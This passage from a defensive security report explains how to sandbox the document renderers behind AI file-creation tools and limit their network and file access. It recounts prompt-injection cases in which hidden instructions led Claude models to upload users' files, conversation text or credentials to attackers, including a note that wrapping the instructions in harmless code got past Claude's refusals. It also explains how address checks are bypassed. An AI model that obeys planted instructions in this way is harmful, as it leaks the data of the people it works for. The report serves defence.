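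A company can make a filter more effective by giving attackers less to learn from. It can keep the detector's scores private, avoid automatic replies that reveal whether a message was blocked, and limit how often one sender can try. In the BrowseSafe++ test, the detector cut the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points after eight attempts, but by only nine after 64.

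## Isolating the rendering process from the host

Escaping can't fix a bug in the code that decodes the supplier's logo. A defender should therefore assume that an attacker's code will one day run inside the renderer and decide in advance what that code can reach.

On an ordinary server, the code has every permission of the user account that runs the renderer. It can read any secrets available to that account, connect to other machines, start programs and leave altered files for the next job. It can also attack the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces file permissions. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open a file or start a process. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them may give an attacker control of the whole machine.

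### Restrictions within one kernel

The easiest precaution is to run the renderer under its own user account, with no administrator rights and write access only to a working folder. To get further, an attacker who takes over the renderer then has to find a file with loose permissions, a privileged program to misuse, or a kernel flaw. Loose permissions are common, since every account can read many of the files on a typical Linux server.

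Linux namespaces give a process its own view of the system. In a separate process namespace, the renderer can't see or stop programs outside it. In a separate network namespace, it may have no network connection. If the operator also gives the renderer a separate set of folders, it can't reach the application's settings, whatever their permissions. To get out, an attacker needs a kernel flaw or a mistake by the operator, such as including a folder that holds secrets.

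A process in a namespace can still make most system calls. A seccomp filter makes the kernel refuse calls that the operator has not allowed, so an attacker needs a kernel flaw that the allowed calls can reach. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes seccomp as the most important security boundary in a Linux container, but notes that strict filters break software. A trivial program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224. Chromium and LibreOffice presumably need closer to 224. Even a moderate filter helps, because rarely used calls probably have more bugs. Research cited in the paper found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

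*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits a process to chosen folders and network ports. It needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start. It can also split a task into stages with different permissions, so the stage that reads private data has no network connection. But Wang and Zheng assume the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, when hostile customers share a server.

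Containers, such as those Docker creates, combine namespaces and seccomp with control groups, which limit memory and processor time. They are convenient, but all containers on a server share its kernel, so one exploitable flaw in the kernel can be enough for an attacker to escape. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) notes that an attacker who escapes an ordinary Docker container might gain administrator rights on the host.

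### Adding a second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the renderer and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work. As gVisor explains, the renderer's system calls go to the Sentry, which handles many of them itself. To open a file outside the sandbox, it asks a separate helper called the Gofer. In 2019, according to Young and colleagues, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 itself. The 55 did not include the usual calls for opening files and network sockets, which attackers often exploit.

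To reach the host, an attacker who controls the renderer must first compromise the Sentry. A seccomp filter limits the Sentry to the few system calls it needs, so the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the Gofer or in the part of the host kernel that those calls reach.

Amazon built Firecracker to run microVMs for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. The renderer runs on a guest kernel inside the microVM, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates the guest's memory from the host's. Amazon designed Firecracker on the assumption that an attacker may control the guest kernel completely.

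The next barrier is Firecracker, which emulates a disk, a network card and little else. It had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, compared with over 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose program that does the same job. An attacker who breaks Firecracker is still confined by what Amazon calls the jailer to separate namespaces, a nearly empty folder and 24 system calls, and also needs a host kernel flaw to reach the host. The weak point is KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, because a flaw there could let an attacker bypass both Firecracker and the jailer. MicroVMs on one server also share its processor, so Amazon turns off some processor features to prevent one customer from inferring another's data from timing.

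WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and a WebAssembly program can call only the functions that its runtime provides. If the runtime provides no function for opening files, the program can't open any. To escape, an attacker has to break the runtime, but if the runtime is part of the main application, no other barrier remains. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a new operating system for short jobs, describes platforms based on WebAssembly as trading security and compatibility for speed and compactness. Developers also have to compile the renderer for WebAssembly, which is realistic for a small PDF library but much harder for a browser. For a small library, it makes sense to run the WebAssembly runtime inside a container.

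All these kinds of isolation software have had flaws, so operators have to keep them updated like any other program.

### Chromium's own sandbox

Chromium has its own sandbox because people constantly open hostile web pages in it. One process, which Chromium calls the renderer process, parses the page and runs its scripts. This report calls it the page process to avoid confusion with the renderer as a whole. A more privileged browser process opens files and network connections for the page process.

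Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers around the page process. The first uses namespaces, or an older equivalent, to cut the process off from files, other programs and the network. The second uses seccomp to protect the kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in an image decoder controls only the page process and needs another flaw, in the browser process or the kernel, to read a password file.

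Chromium's sandbox does not prevent SSRF. If the page contains a frame with an internal address, the browser process fetches it, because loading frames is a normal browser function. For the same reason, the sandbox lets a page opened from disk display local files. A company that uses Chromium to make PDFs therefore also needs rules that restrict network and file access.

Many PDF services turn the sandbox off. Chromium has to create namespaces to build the sandbox's first layer, but Docker's default settings block this, so Chromium stops with the message "No usable sandbox!" The quickest fix is the `--no-sandbox` option, which Chromium provides for testing. Puppeteer Guide's *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox* warns that AI coding agents also generate code with this option. The PDFs look the same without the sandbox, so developers have little reason to revisit the setting.

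Without the browser's sandbox, a single bug in the process that renders the page can give an attacker access to everything the browser can reach in its container, including environment variables and the network. To reach the host, the attacker then has to escape only the container, not the sandbox as well.

Security settings outside Docker can cause the same error. *Fixing Chrome’s “No usable sandbox!” During Web Requests with Browsershot and Puppeteer* (Beales, 2026) describes a web application that could not generate PDFs because the service running its PHP code was not allowed to create namespaces. The restriction was a security measure, but responding with `--no-sandbox` would probably have made the server less safe.

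There are two common ways to keep Chrome's sandbox on inside Docker. Puppeteer, a library for controlling Chrome, offers a ready-made container image that does this, but according to its documentation, users should grant the container a Linux privilege called SYS_ADMIN. Browserless' *How to run Puppeteer in Docker without the crashes* instead uses a seccomp profile that allows `clone`, the system call Chrome uses to create namespaces. In both cases, Chrome should run under an ordinary user account.

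The seccomp profile is a better way to keep Chrome's sandbox than granting SYS_ADMIN. SYS_ADMIN covers a wide range of administrator powers, most of which Chrome doesn't need, so granting it weakens the container. The choice matters less inside a microVM, where those powers apply only to the guest kernel.

### What the stronger sandboxes cost

Measurements of start-up time vary widely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. The table gives times per sandbox. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) and *Nanvix* present systems that compete with gVisor and Firecracker, so the researchers had little reason to tune those two.

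| Study | What the time covers | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, 2019 | Creation and removal | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – |
| Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Boot, without networking | – | – | Under 0.13 s |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, 2025 | Start-up | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.4 s |
| *Nanvix*, 2026 | First reply from a tiny web server | – | 0.16 s | 1.06 s |
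| *Nanvix*, 2026 | The same, from a saved snapshot | – | – | 0.07 s |

Amazon's own startup figure for Firecracker depends on a stripped-down guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 0.9 seconds longer in the same test, which may explain much of the difference from later results. In *Nanvix*, one in a hundred gVisor starts took about 1.2 seconds or more, which the median does not show.

Neither system needs much extra memory. Firecracker used about 3 MB per microVM in 2020, on top of the memory the operator assigned to the guest, and gVisor's designers aimed for 15 MB.

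gVisor's larger cost comes while the program runs. In 2019, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long, about half a millisecond, because the request went through the Gofer. A renderer that opened a thousand fonts and library files would have spent about half a second on this. Files in the Sentry's own memory opened about 18 times faster than that, so operators could avoid most of the delay by putting fonts and libraries there.

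These figures are out of date. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) announced a faster way of intercepting system calls, so a company should time its own renderer before ruling gVisor out.

Firecracker has little effect on calculation speed, but in 2020 it handled only about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured one sandbox while up to seven others on the same server kept requesting memory. Ordinary containers slowed down as the others started, but Firecracker did not.

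The choice between Firecracker and gVisor may depend on the server. Firecracker needs the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud servers don't offer because they are virtual machines themselves. gVisor can run without those features, though its *Performance Guide* says the version using KVM runs poorly inside another virtual machine.

Loading the renderer can take longer than starting the sandbox. Operators can avoid both delays with a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory taken after the program has loaded. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, restored 50 snapshots of different sizes in gVisor. The restore time T, in seconds, closely followed

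T = 0.32 + 0.0031 S,

where S is the size of the snapshot in megabytes. A 100 MB snapshot would therefore take about 0.63 seconds. In a separate test, loading one of three large Python libraries from disk took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds even with precompiled code, while restoring a snapshot with the library already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A WeasyPrint service, also written in Python, might benefit in the same way.

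### A capacity example

Suppose a company makes 10,000 documents a day and starts a new microVM for each. That is one document every 8.6 seconds on average, but office work is uneven, so suppose a fifth of them fall in the busiest hour. The rate in that hour is

2,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.56 documents per second.

If each microVM exists for 10 seconds, including start-up and removal, the average number running at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the lifetime:

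0.56 × 10 ≈ 5.6.

This relationship is known as Little's law. Requests tend to cluster, so the company needs capacity for more microVMs than the average. If requests arrive independently and at random, more than 12 microVMs would be needed only about 0.5% of the time, and the excess requests could wait in a queue. At 1 GB each, 12 microVMs need 12 GB of memory. If each document takes 5 seconds of processor time, the company needs about three processor cores on average during the busiest hour.

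A single modest server could handle this load, with a second as a backup. *Nanvix* measured sustained rates of 43 new Firecracker microVMs and 8.6 new gVisor sandboxes per second on a 20-core server, 77 and 15 times the rate in this example. Those sandboxes ran only a tiny web server, so in practice rendering would use up the processor's capacity long before starting the sandboxes did.

The company can also use Little's law to calculate how many microVMs to start in advance to hide the delay. Each start takes 1.06 seconds, and 0.56 × 1.06 ≈ 0.6, so one is enough on average and a few would cover most bursts. Amazon sizes Lambda's reserve of ready microVMs the same way.

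Much larger services also create sandboxes at this rate. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for training AI models that runs about 3 million sandboxes a day on roughly 160 servers, or nearly 19,000 per server. Those servers are much bigger than the one in the example, with almost 190 cores each, and not every job gets a new container.

Renting would also be affordable. In October 2025, Anthropic charged developers $0.05 per hour for its code execution containers, with a five-minute minimum. At that price, 10,000 separate sessions a day, each billed at the minimum, would cost about $42, plus the cost of the model.

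### One sandbox per document

Many document services keep a pool of workers, copies of the renderer that keep running from one job to the next. This avoids start-up delays, but an attacker who takes over a worker can read or alter every document it handles afterwards. If 12 workers share 10,000 documents a day and restart each night, one hostile document early in the morning could expose more than 800 others. With a new sandbox for each document, the attacker gets only the contents of that job.

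Even when a renderer is strongly isolated from the host, documents from different users can share a sandbox. In 2020, AWS Lambda kept each microVM for up to 12 hours and used it for many requests to the same function, one at a time. Each function belongs to one Amazon customer, so this kept Amazon's customers apart. But if a company ran its PDF renderer in a Lambda function, documents from all the company's users could pass through the same microVM.

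DeepSeek makes a similar trade-off for its shortest jobs, running them in existing containers and then doing what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort cleanup". That may be acceptable when one organisation owns all the jobs, but it is a poor way to keep competitors' price quotes separate, because a clean-up script removes only what its author thought to remove.

A single-use sandbox for the chair comparison would work like this:

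1. The application starts a new sandbox from a read-only image that contains the renderer and the company's fonts.
2. It copies in the page and the approved logos, but no passwords or access keys.
3. The renderer writes the PDF to an empty output folder.
4. The application copies out one ordinary file with the expected name, up to a maximum size.
5. It destroys the sandbox, whether or not the job succeeded.

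Sandboxes can safely share fonts if none of them can change the originals. A shared, writable font cache is dangerous because a hostile document might replace a common font with one that draws a 9 as a 1, which would alter the prices in someone else's PDF. LibreOffice's user profile needs the same protection because it holds the macro settings, which a hijacked job could relax for the next job. In Readie, every sandbox writes to a temporary layer in memory on top of a read-only file system, so its changes are lost when the sandbox ends.

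Every sandbox restored from a snapshot starts with whatever was in memory when the operator saved the snapshot, so the operator should save it before any customer's data or credentials enter the sandbox. The restored copies also start with the same random-number state, which the operator must refresh in each copy if the program uses random numbers for security.

The renderer doesn't need credentials for the document store, because the application can save the PDF after the sandbox has shut down. Keeping the credentials out of the sandbox means they can't leak from it, even if the isolation fails.

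A hijacked renderer could still change the three suppliers' prices in the PDF, or send them out if the sandbox's rules for outbound traffic allowed it. The application should also treat the finished PDF as untrusted. Dangerzone, which rebuilds suspicious documents, is designed for such files.

### Limits on time, memory and output

An attacker can stop the service with a crafted file that never escapes the rendering process. jsPDF, one of the libraries in PT Swarm's study, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-57810). If an application passed a crafted PNG to jsPDF's function for adding images, jsPDF kept the processor busy and the application stopped responding. Version 3.0.2 fixed the flaw in August 2025.

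An image that hangs jsPDF in a visitor's browser freezes only that visitor's tab, but on a server it can stop PDF generation for everyone. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, normally executes an application's code on a single thread, so the application can't answer other users while jsPDF is stuck. A timer on the same thread can't stop the job, because its code can't run until jsPDF finishes. A separate process has to enforce the time limit by killing the job if it runs too long.

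The company might set these limits for chair comparisons and similar reports:

| Limit | Example | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 30 seconds | A program outside the sandbox |
| Memory | 1 GB | A control group, or the size of the microVM |
| Number of processes | 100 | A control group, or the microVM's memory limit |
| Temporary disk space | 200 MB | The size of the sandbox's disk |
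| Output file | 20 MB | The application, as it copies the file out |
| Pages | 100 | A second sandbox, after rendering |

The memory limit should count the memory a program actually uses. Browsers reserve much more address space than they fill, so a limit on reserved space can stop Chromium from starting. Sandlock counts reserved space by watching system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy programs but regard control groups as stronger against deliberate attacks.

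An input size limit can't replace a memory limit, because a small compressed image can expand to billions of pixels. The page limit mostly protects the people and systems that receive the file, including printers and other AI systems. The pages should be counted in a new sandbox, because a hijacked renderer could report a false number and counting them requires parsing a PDF that an attacker may have written.

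When a job exceeds its time limit, the operator should destroy the whole sandbox. Ending only the main process may leave others running, since Chromium and LibreOffice both start several. Many job queues automatically retry failed jobs, so a document that always exceeds the limit could repeatedly occupy a worker.

Even with these limits, an attacker could keep all 12 microVMs occupied by sending 24 hostile documents a minute, each of which runs until the 30-second limit. The company therefore also needs a limit per user, for example two documents at a time.

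### What AI providers publish

In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation for its code execution tool, each container had one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet access. Anthropic promised "full isolation" from the host and from other containers, but did not name the technology. An ordinary Docker container, gVisor and a microVM could all fit that description, and an attacker would have to break something different in each.

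According to the same documentation, a developer could reuse a container for up to 30 days after its creation by giving its identifier. This is useful when a user wants to revise a report. However, Anthropic tied containers to the developer's workspace, not to individual customers. A company that reused one container for all its customers would have mixed their files, despite Anthropic's isolation.

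Amazon has published much more about Firecracker, including its source code, the jailer's restrictions and how long Lambda reuses a microVM. DeepSeek's paper names the isolation method for each type of job and rates the methods, with reused containers lowest. But Lambda is a general computing service, and the paper covers sandboxes for training and testing models, not for making files in DeepSeek's chat app.

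*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers, cites sandbox documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That documentation covers the companies' coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, so ChatGPT and the Gemini app may not isolate file creation in the same way.

Providers may have good reasons to withhold some details about their sandboxes, but answering a few questions would help customers without helping attackers much. A company that plans to send confidential quotes through a document generator can ask whether different customers' sandboxes share a kernel, whether a sandbox ever handles more than one user's files, and when the provider deletes the sandbox.

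## Limiting the network and files a renderer can reach

A renderer can leak private data without escaping its sandbox, either by sending the data out in a request or by including the contents of a private file in the PDF. Process isolation doesn't prevent either leak, because loading images and opening files are normal parts of rendering.

The operator therefore needs separate limits on what the renderer can contact and what it can read. In 2024, WeasyPrint could attach any file or web response to a PDF regardless of the developer's fetch function. Corgea's *WeasyPrint allows the attachment of arbitrary files and URLs to a PDF* lists two workarounds that the maintainers suggested: checking that the HTML defines no attachments, or running WeasyPrint in a sandbox that blocks the file system and the network. The sandbox would also have contained similar flaws that researchers later found in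 WeasyPrint.

### Fetching first and rendering offline

In the strictest design, the renderer has no network connection. Trusted code collects everything the page needs beforehand:

1. The application lists the images and fonts for the document, using its own records.
2. A small fetching program downloads any that the company doesn't already have, from approved hosts only and up to a maximum size.
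3. The program identifies each file's format from its contents and accepts only a few, such as PNG and JPEG. This keeps out the PostScript "images" that WeasyPrint could pass on to Ghostscript.
4. The application copies the files into the renderer's input folder and makes the page refer to those copies.
5. The renderer starts in a network namespace with no connection to anything outside.

The list of addresses to download must not come from the page that the model wrote. If the trusted fetching program downloaded every address in that page, injected instructions could lead the model to write a competitor's prices into one of them, and the program would send those prices to the server at that address.

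This design suits reports whose contents developers can predict. A page that loads a live map or chart from a website would print with that part missing.

A filtering proxy is more flexible. The renderer sends its requests to the proxy, which forwards only the permitted ones, and a firewall blocks every other route out. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) calls this arrangement preferable for companies that can maintain it, and recommends Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe. Smokescreen blocks requests to internal addresses by default, and developers can set different permitted domains for each program that uses it. The company can also log outgoing requests in one place, at the proxy.

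The third option is a check inside the renderer's fetch function, as in Local Deep Research. It is the easiest to add, but it covers only the requests that go through that function. HOL (2026), a vulnerability feed, records that WeasyPrint loaded resources in seven places and used the developer's fetch function in only five. One of the other two was an option for adding style sheets, and WeasyPrint also skipped the check for any style sheets that those imported. Version 70.0 fixed this in September 2026.

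| Design | Requests it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch first, render offline | All of them, even from a hijacked renderer | Pages can use only what the application prepared |
| Filtering proxy and firewall | All of them, if the firewall has no gaps | Any permitted host may be able to receive data |
| Check in the fetch function | Those that the renderer passes to the function | Some options, helper programs and hijacked code bypass it |

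A company could use the proxy and the fetch function together, but Include Security points out that someone then has to keep two copies of the same list in sync.

### How address checks fail

All three designs may need code that decides whether an address is safe. That is harder than it looks.

A redirect from a public server to an internal one is the simplest way around a check on addresses. It worked against WeasyPrint before version 68.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2034* (2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a page requested an attachment from the attacker's server, and the finished PDF contained an internal service's reply. The defence is to turn off automatic redirects, or to follow them one at a time, checking each new address like the first and stopping after a few redirects.

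Even without a redirect, a name can lead to two different places. Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numeric address behind a name, and whoever owns the name controls the answer. In DNS rebinding, the attacker gives a public address when the check looks up the name and an internal one when the renderer looks it up again to connect. Include Security demonstrated this with a free service that switches between two addresses. Suppose that each lookup returns either address with equal probability. An attempt then succeeds only if the first lookup gives the public address and the second the internal one, which happens a quarter of the time. But a page can contain ten images with ten different names, and the chance that at least one gets through is

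1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

An attacker who runs the name server can return a different address after the first lookup. A renderer can prevent this by looking up the name once and connecting to the address that passed the check. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, proposes requiring this of MCP servers, along with limits on outgoing traffic that don't depend on the application's own checks.

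Attackers can also write the same address in different ways. The number 2130706433 and the short form 127.1 both mean 127.0.0.1, the server itself. IPv6, the newer addressing system, adds more variants. In a web address, anything between the slashes and an "@" sign is a user name or password, so an address that starts with an approved site's name can lead somewhere else. Two libraries may read an odd address differently, so one may approve an address that the other connects to as a different destination. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol tells developers not to write their own code for these checks. A well-tested library should convert the address to its numeric form, and the program should check and use only that form.

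Blocking the standard private ranges still leaves some companies' internal servers reachable. As Include Security notes, these servers have public addresses and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders out. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) advises against blocklists and recommends an allowlist of schemes, ports and destinations.

The scheme is the part of an address before the colon. A program contacts a website when the scheme is `https` and opens a file on its own disk when it is `file`. Some programming languages add other schemes. MDN recommends that most applications allow only `https`, which blocks all the others.

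DNS can leak data even when the renderer never connects to anything. Suppose injected instructions make the model write an image address whose host name begins with a competitor's price. Looking up that address sends the host name to the domain's name server, which the attacker runs, and the attacker reads the price in the server's log. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-55284). Hidden instructions could make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, send a developer's secrets out in DNS requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

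Looking up a name can send out data encoded in it, so a fetch function should compare the name with the allowlist before looking it up to check its address. With a proxy, the operator can remove DNS from the sandbox entirely and have the proxy look up only approved names.

### Protecting the metadata service

The cloud metadata service needs its own protection because its credentials can give an attacker access to other cloud resources. According to a University of Wisconsin course text from April 2026, an attacker used SSRF to obtain credentials from the metadata service at the bank Capital One in 2019, and the breach exposed the data of over 100 million people.

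The newer version of Amazon's service requires a token. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* explains that a program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used for uploading, to get a secret token, and then include that token with every request for information. An image or frame in a page can't get a token because the renderer fetches both with an ordinary GET request. A token lasts at most six hours, and AWS accepts it only from the server that requested it.

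A token doesn't stop an attacker who controls the renderer, since the attacker's code can send a PUT request like any other program. A second Amazon setting, the hop limit, controls how many network steps the reply containing the token can travel. With a limit of 1, the reply usually can't reach a container that has its own network connection. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives 2 as the default for servers that run Amazon Linux 2023, so that programs in containers can use the service. A renderer doesn't need the service, so a company that runs a server only for rendering can lower the limit to 1. Administrators can also require tokens for all new servers in an account.

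A network rule that blocks the sandbox from reaching the cloud metadata service is simpler and stronger, because it stops every type of request. The rule must cover both 169.254.169.254 and the IPv6 address fd00:ec2::254, which an IPv4-only rule would miss. Better still, the rule can deny all traffic except for listed exceptions, which also blocks access to internal services the operator has forgotten. A firewall at the edge of the server may not intercept requests from the renderer to other programs on the same machine, so the renderer also needs its own network namespace.

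The operator can also give the rendering server no cloud role, so that the service has no role credentials to hand out.

### Limiting files

The operator can limit which files the renderer can reach in much the same way, by leaving the rest out of the sandbox. A renderer needs its own program files, some fonts, the page and the approved images. The operator can make the system and input folder read-only and let the renderer write only to an output folder and a small temporary one. If hostile markup then makes the renderer open the password file, the PDF will show the one in the disposable sandbox, which is nearly empty.

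Secrets often reach a renderer through environment variables, which it normally inherits from the application that starts it. An attacker could use LibreOffice's placeholder flaw to obtain these variables. Linux also presents a program's variables as a file, so a renderer that can open local files may be able to print them in a document. The application should start the renderer with a new, short list of variables, such as the language and time zone.

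An Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows why secrets should be out of reach altogether. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step was to read the colleague's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The instruction came from the user, so filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

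Symbolic links, which are small files that redirect a program to another file, can undermine a folder limit. If the application checks that a path lies inside the input folder and then opens a link there, it may read a file outside the folder. Anthropic advises resolving links and relative paths before checking. A hostile program could still replace a file with a link after the check but before the application opens it. To guard against this, recent versions of Linux let a program open a file only if the path never leaves a given folder.

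The output folder is the more dangerous place for symbolic links. A hijacked renderer could leave a link there named `comparison.pdf` that points to `/etc/passwd` or the application's settings. The link leads to nothing valuable inside the sandbox, but if the application opens it from outside with its own permissions, the application could send the user a private file from the host as the finished document. The application should therefore refuse links and accept only ordinary files.

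### The approved domain in Claude's sandbox

Claude's file creation feature depends on outgoing network access for some jobs, because Claude may need to install a library that the sandbox lacks. Anthropic gives organisations four settings:

| Setting | What code in the sandbox can contact |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing; only pre-installed software is available |
| Package managers only | Approved sources of software, such as npm, PyPI and GitHub |
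| Package managers and specific domains | The same, plus domains that the organisation adds |
| All domains | Everything except a legal blocklist |

Free, Pro and Max accounts start with access to the approved sources, and Enterprise accounts start with none. For Team accounts, Anthropic's help page lists both defaults in different places, so an owner should check the setting. Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with access off.

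The list of domains allowed under "Package managers only" also included api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own service for developers. Willison had noticed it there at the feature's launch, along with signs of a proxy enforcing the list. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed how an attacker could use it. A user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them, saving text from an earlier conversation as a file in the sandbox and then running code that uploaded the file through Anthropic's Files API. The code used an API key from the attacker's document, so the file went to the attacker's account.

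Each upload could be as large as 30 MB. Claude often refused to follow the attack's instructions, apparently because an API key in a document looked suspicious, until Rehberger surrounded the instructions with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and the report was closed an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of Anthropic's programme. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed a process error. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

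In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that it had the same weakness. The demonstration used a folder of property documents and a Word file with instructions hidden in tiny white text. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, uploaded a loan estimate containing parts of people's Social Security numbers. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. Anthropic responded that updates to Cowork's virtual machine were on the way, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

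By May 2026 Anthropic had put a new proxy inside that virtual machine. It passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the attacker's behalf. The proxy runs inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer request. Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the file creation sandbox in the Claude app, where Rehberger found the flaw, has an equivalent.

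Other routes may remain open. Anthropic says on its help page that turning off network access removes the risk of a leak "entirely", but notes further down that connections to MCP servers still work. In Cowork, web search and web fetching also bypassed the network controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. On 29 May 2026, PromptArmor recorded a change that lets administrators apply the allowlist to pages Cowork fetches from search results.

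### Accounts and actions, as well as domains

Anthropic now treats adding a domain to an allowlist as granting access to every function at that domain. Code allowed to contact api.anthropic.com, for example, could upload files to anyone's Anthropic account. Many other useful domains, such as GitHub, also accept uploads from anyone with an account, and Rehberger thought that other domains on Claude's list might allow similar attacks.

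A better allowlist specifies three things. If A is the set of permitted combinations, the proxy should pass a request only when

(account, action, destination) ∈ A.

For a software source, the entry might allow anonymous downloads and no uploads. For a document store, it might let the company's own account add one file to one folder. The University of Wisconsin text gives a similar rule for SSRF in general, to check both the host and the operation.

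The proxy has to read requests to control which account they use and what they do. When traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy such as Smokescreen can read only the host and port. The operator can configure the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, which lets the proxy decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. The proxy can then remove any key sent from the sandbox and add the company's own, so uploads can go only to the company's account. This makes the proxy a valuable target and adds custom code. Anthropic found that gVisor and the virtual machines held up but its custom proxy failed.

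The company can often avoid the problem by keeping a read-only copy of the software packages it uses on an internal server, or by installing them in the sandbox image beforehand. A renderer that only makes PDFs rarely needs any exception.

### A policy for the chair quotes

The company might write these rules for the purchasing department's document tool:

1. The renderer has no network connection and no access to DNS.
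2. The page can refer to a logo only by an identifier from the company's supplier records. A supplier without an approved logo appears by name.
3. The sandbox contains a read-only system with fonts, a read-only folder with this page and its logos, an empty output folder and a small temporary folder.
4. The sandbox receives no passwords, keys or inherited environment variables. The server it runs on has no cloud role.
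5. The application accepts one ordinary file called `comparison.pdf`, up to 20 MB, and stores it using its own credentials.
6. While the quotes are in the model's input, the assistant can't open web pages, use outside MCP servers or send email without the manager's approval.

Suppose first that the third supplier puts a frame in a product name, and a developer has forgotten to escape the name. The frame points to a public server that redirects to the metadata service. Under rule 1, the renderer can't contact even the public server, so the PDF has an empty box where the frame should be. If an administrator later gives the sandbox a network connection by mistake, there are still no role credentials to steal under rule 4.

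In the second attack, hidden text in the email instructs the model to add an image whose address contains the other suppliers' prices. Under rule 2, the model has no field for such an address, and if the markup gets into the page anyway, rule 1 prevents both the request and the DNS lookup. The model might instead follow an instruction to open the address with a web tool. The renderer's sandbox can't prevent that, so the policy also needs rule 6.

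In the third attack, an employee approves a crafted logo that exploits a bug in the image decoder and gives the attacker's code control of the renderer. The code can read fonts, the logos and a page with all three quotes, but it can't send them anywhere. It also puts a link to the application's settings in the output folder, but the application rejects the link under rule 5.

The attacker's code can still alter the prices in the PDF. It could also hide all three quotes in the file's metadata, where the suppliers could read them if the manager forwarded the comparison. None of the six rules prevents either attack, because the renderer has to read the quotes and write the file.

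## Dangerous content inside the finished file

Once the application copies the finished PDF out of the sandbox, the sandbox's restrictions no longer apply. A PDF viewer on the manager's computer then interprets the file with the manager's permissions, which usually let it read the manager's documents, contact servers on the internal network and open websites where the manager is logged in. A renderer can therefore produce a harmful file by accurately copying harmful content, even if nobody has hijacked it and its sandbox has no flaws.

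A fixed template with escaped slots keeps most active content out of the file. A tool that accepts HTML lets in links, white text and perhaps attachments. A model that runs its own code can also produce files with scripts or macros. If the assistant appends the supplier's original quote to the comparison, some of that file's links and actions may be copied with its pages.

### PDF

The PDF specification runs to about 1,300 pages and covers forms, JavaScript, 3D animations and attached files, though many people consider PDFs safer than Word documents. It also defines actions, which are instructions to the viewer, for example to open a web address, submit a form, run a script or start a program. An ordinary link triggers an action when someone clicks it, but a PDF can also tie an action to an event that needs no click, such as someone opening, printing or closing the document.

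In *Processing Dangerous Paths* (2021), Müller, Noss and colleagues searched the PDF specification for every route from an event, through an action, to a file, web address or network folder. They built 209 test files and opened them by hand in 28 PDF applications with default settings. They did not count an attack as successful if the application asked for confirmation first. At least one attack worked in 26 of the 28 applications.

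| What a test file did | Applications affected |
|---|---|
| Used up the computer's memory | 20 |
| Contacted the researchers' server | 17 |
| Sent them a hash (a scrambled form) of the user's Windows password | 12 of the 18 on Windows |
| Sent them what the user had typed into a form | 11 |
| Changed the contents of a form | 6 |
| Started a program stored inside the PDF | 6 |
| Sent them any file from the disk | 3 |
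| Wrote to files on the disk | 2 |

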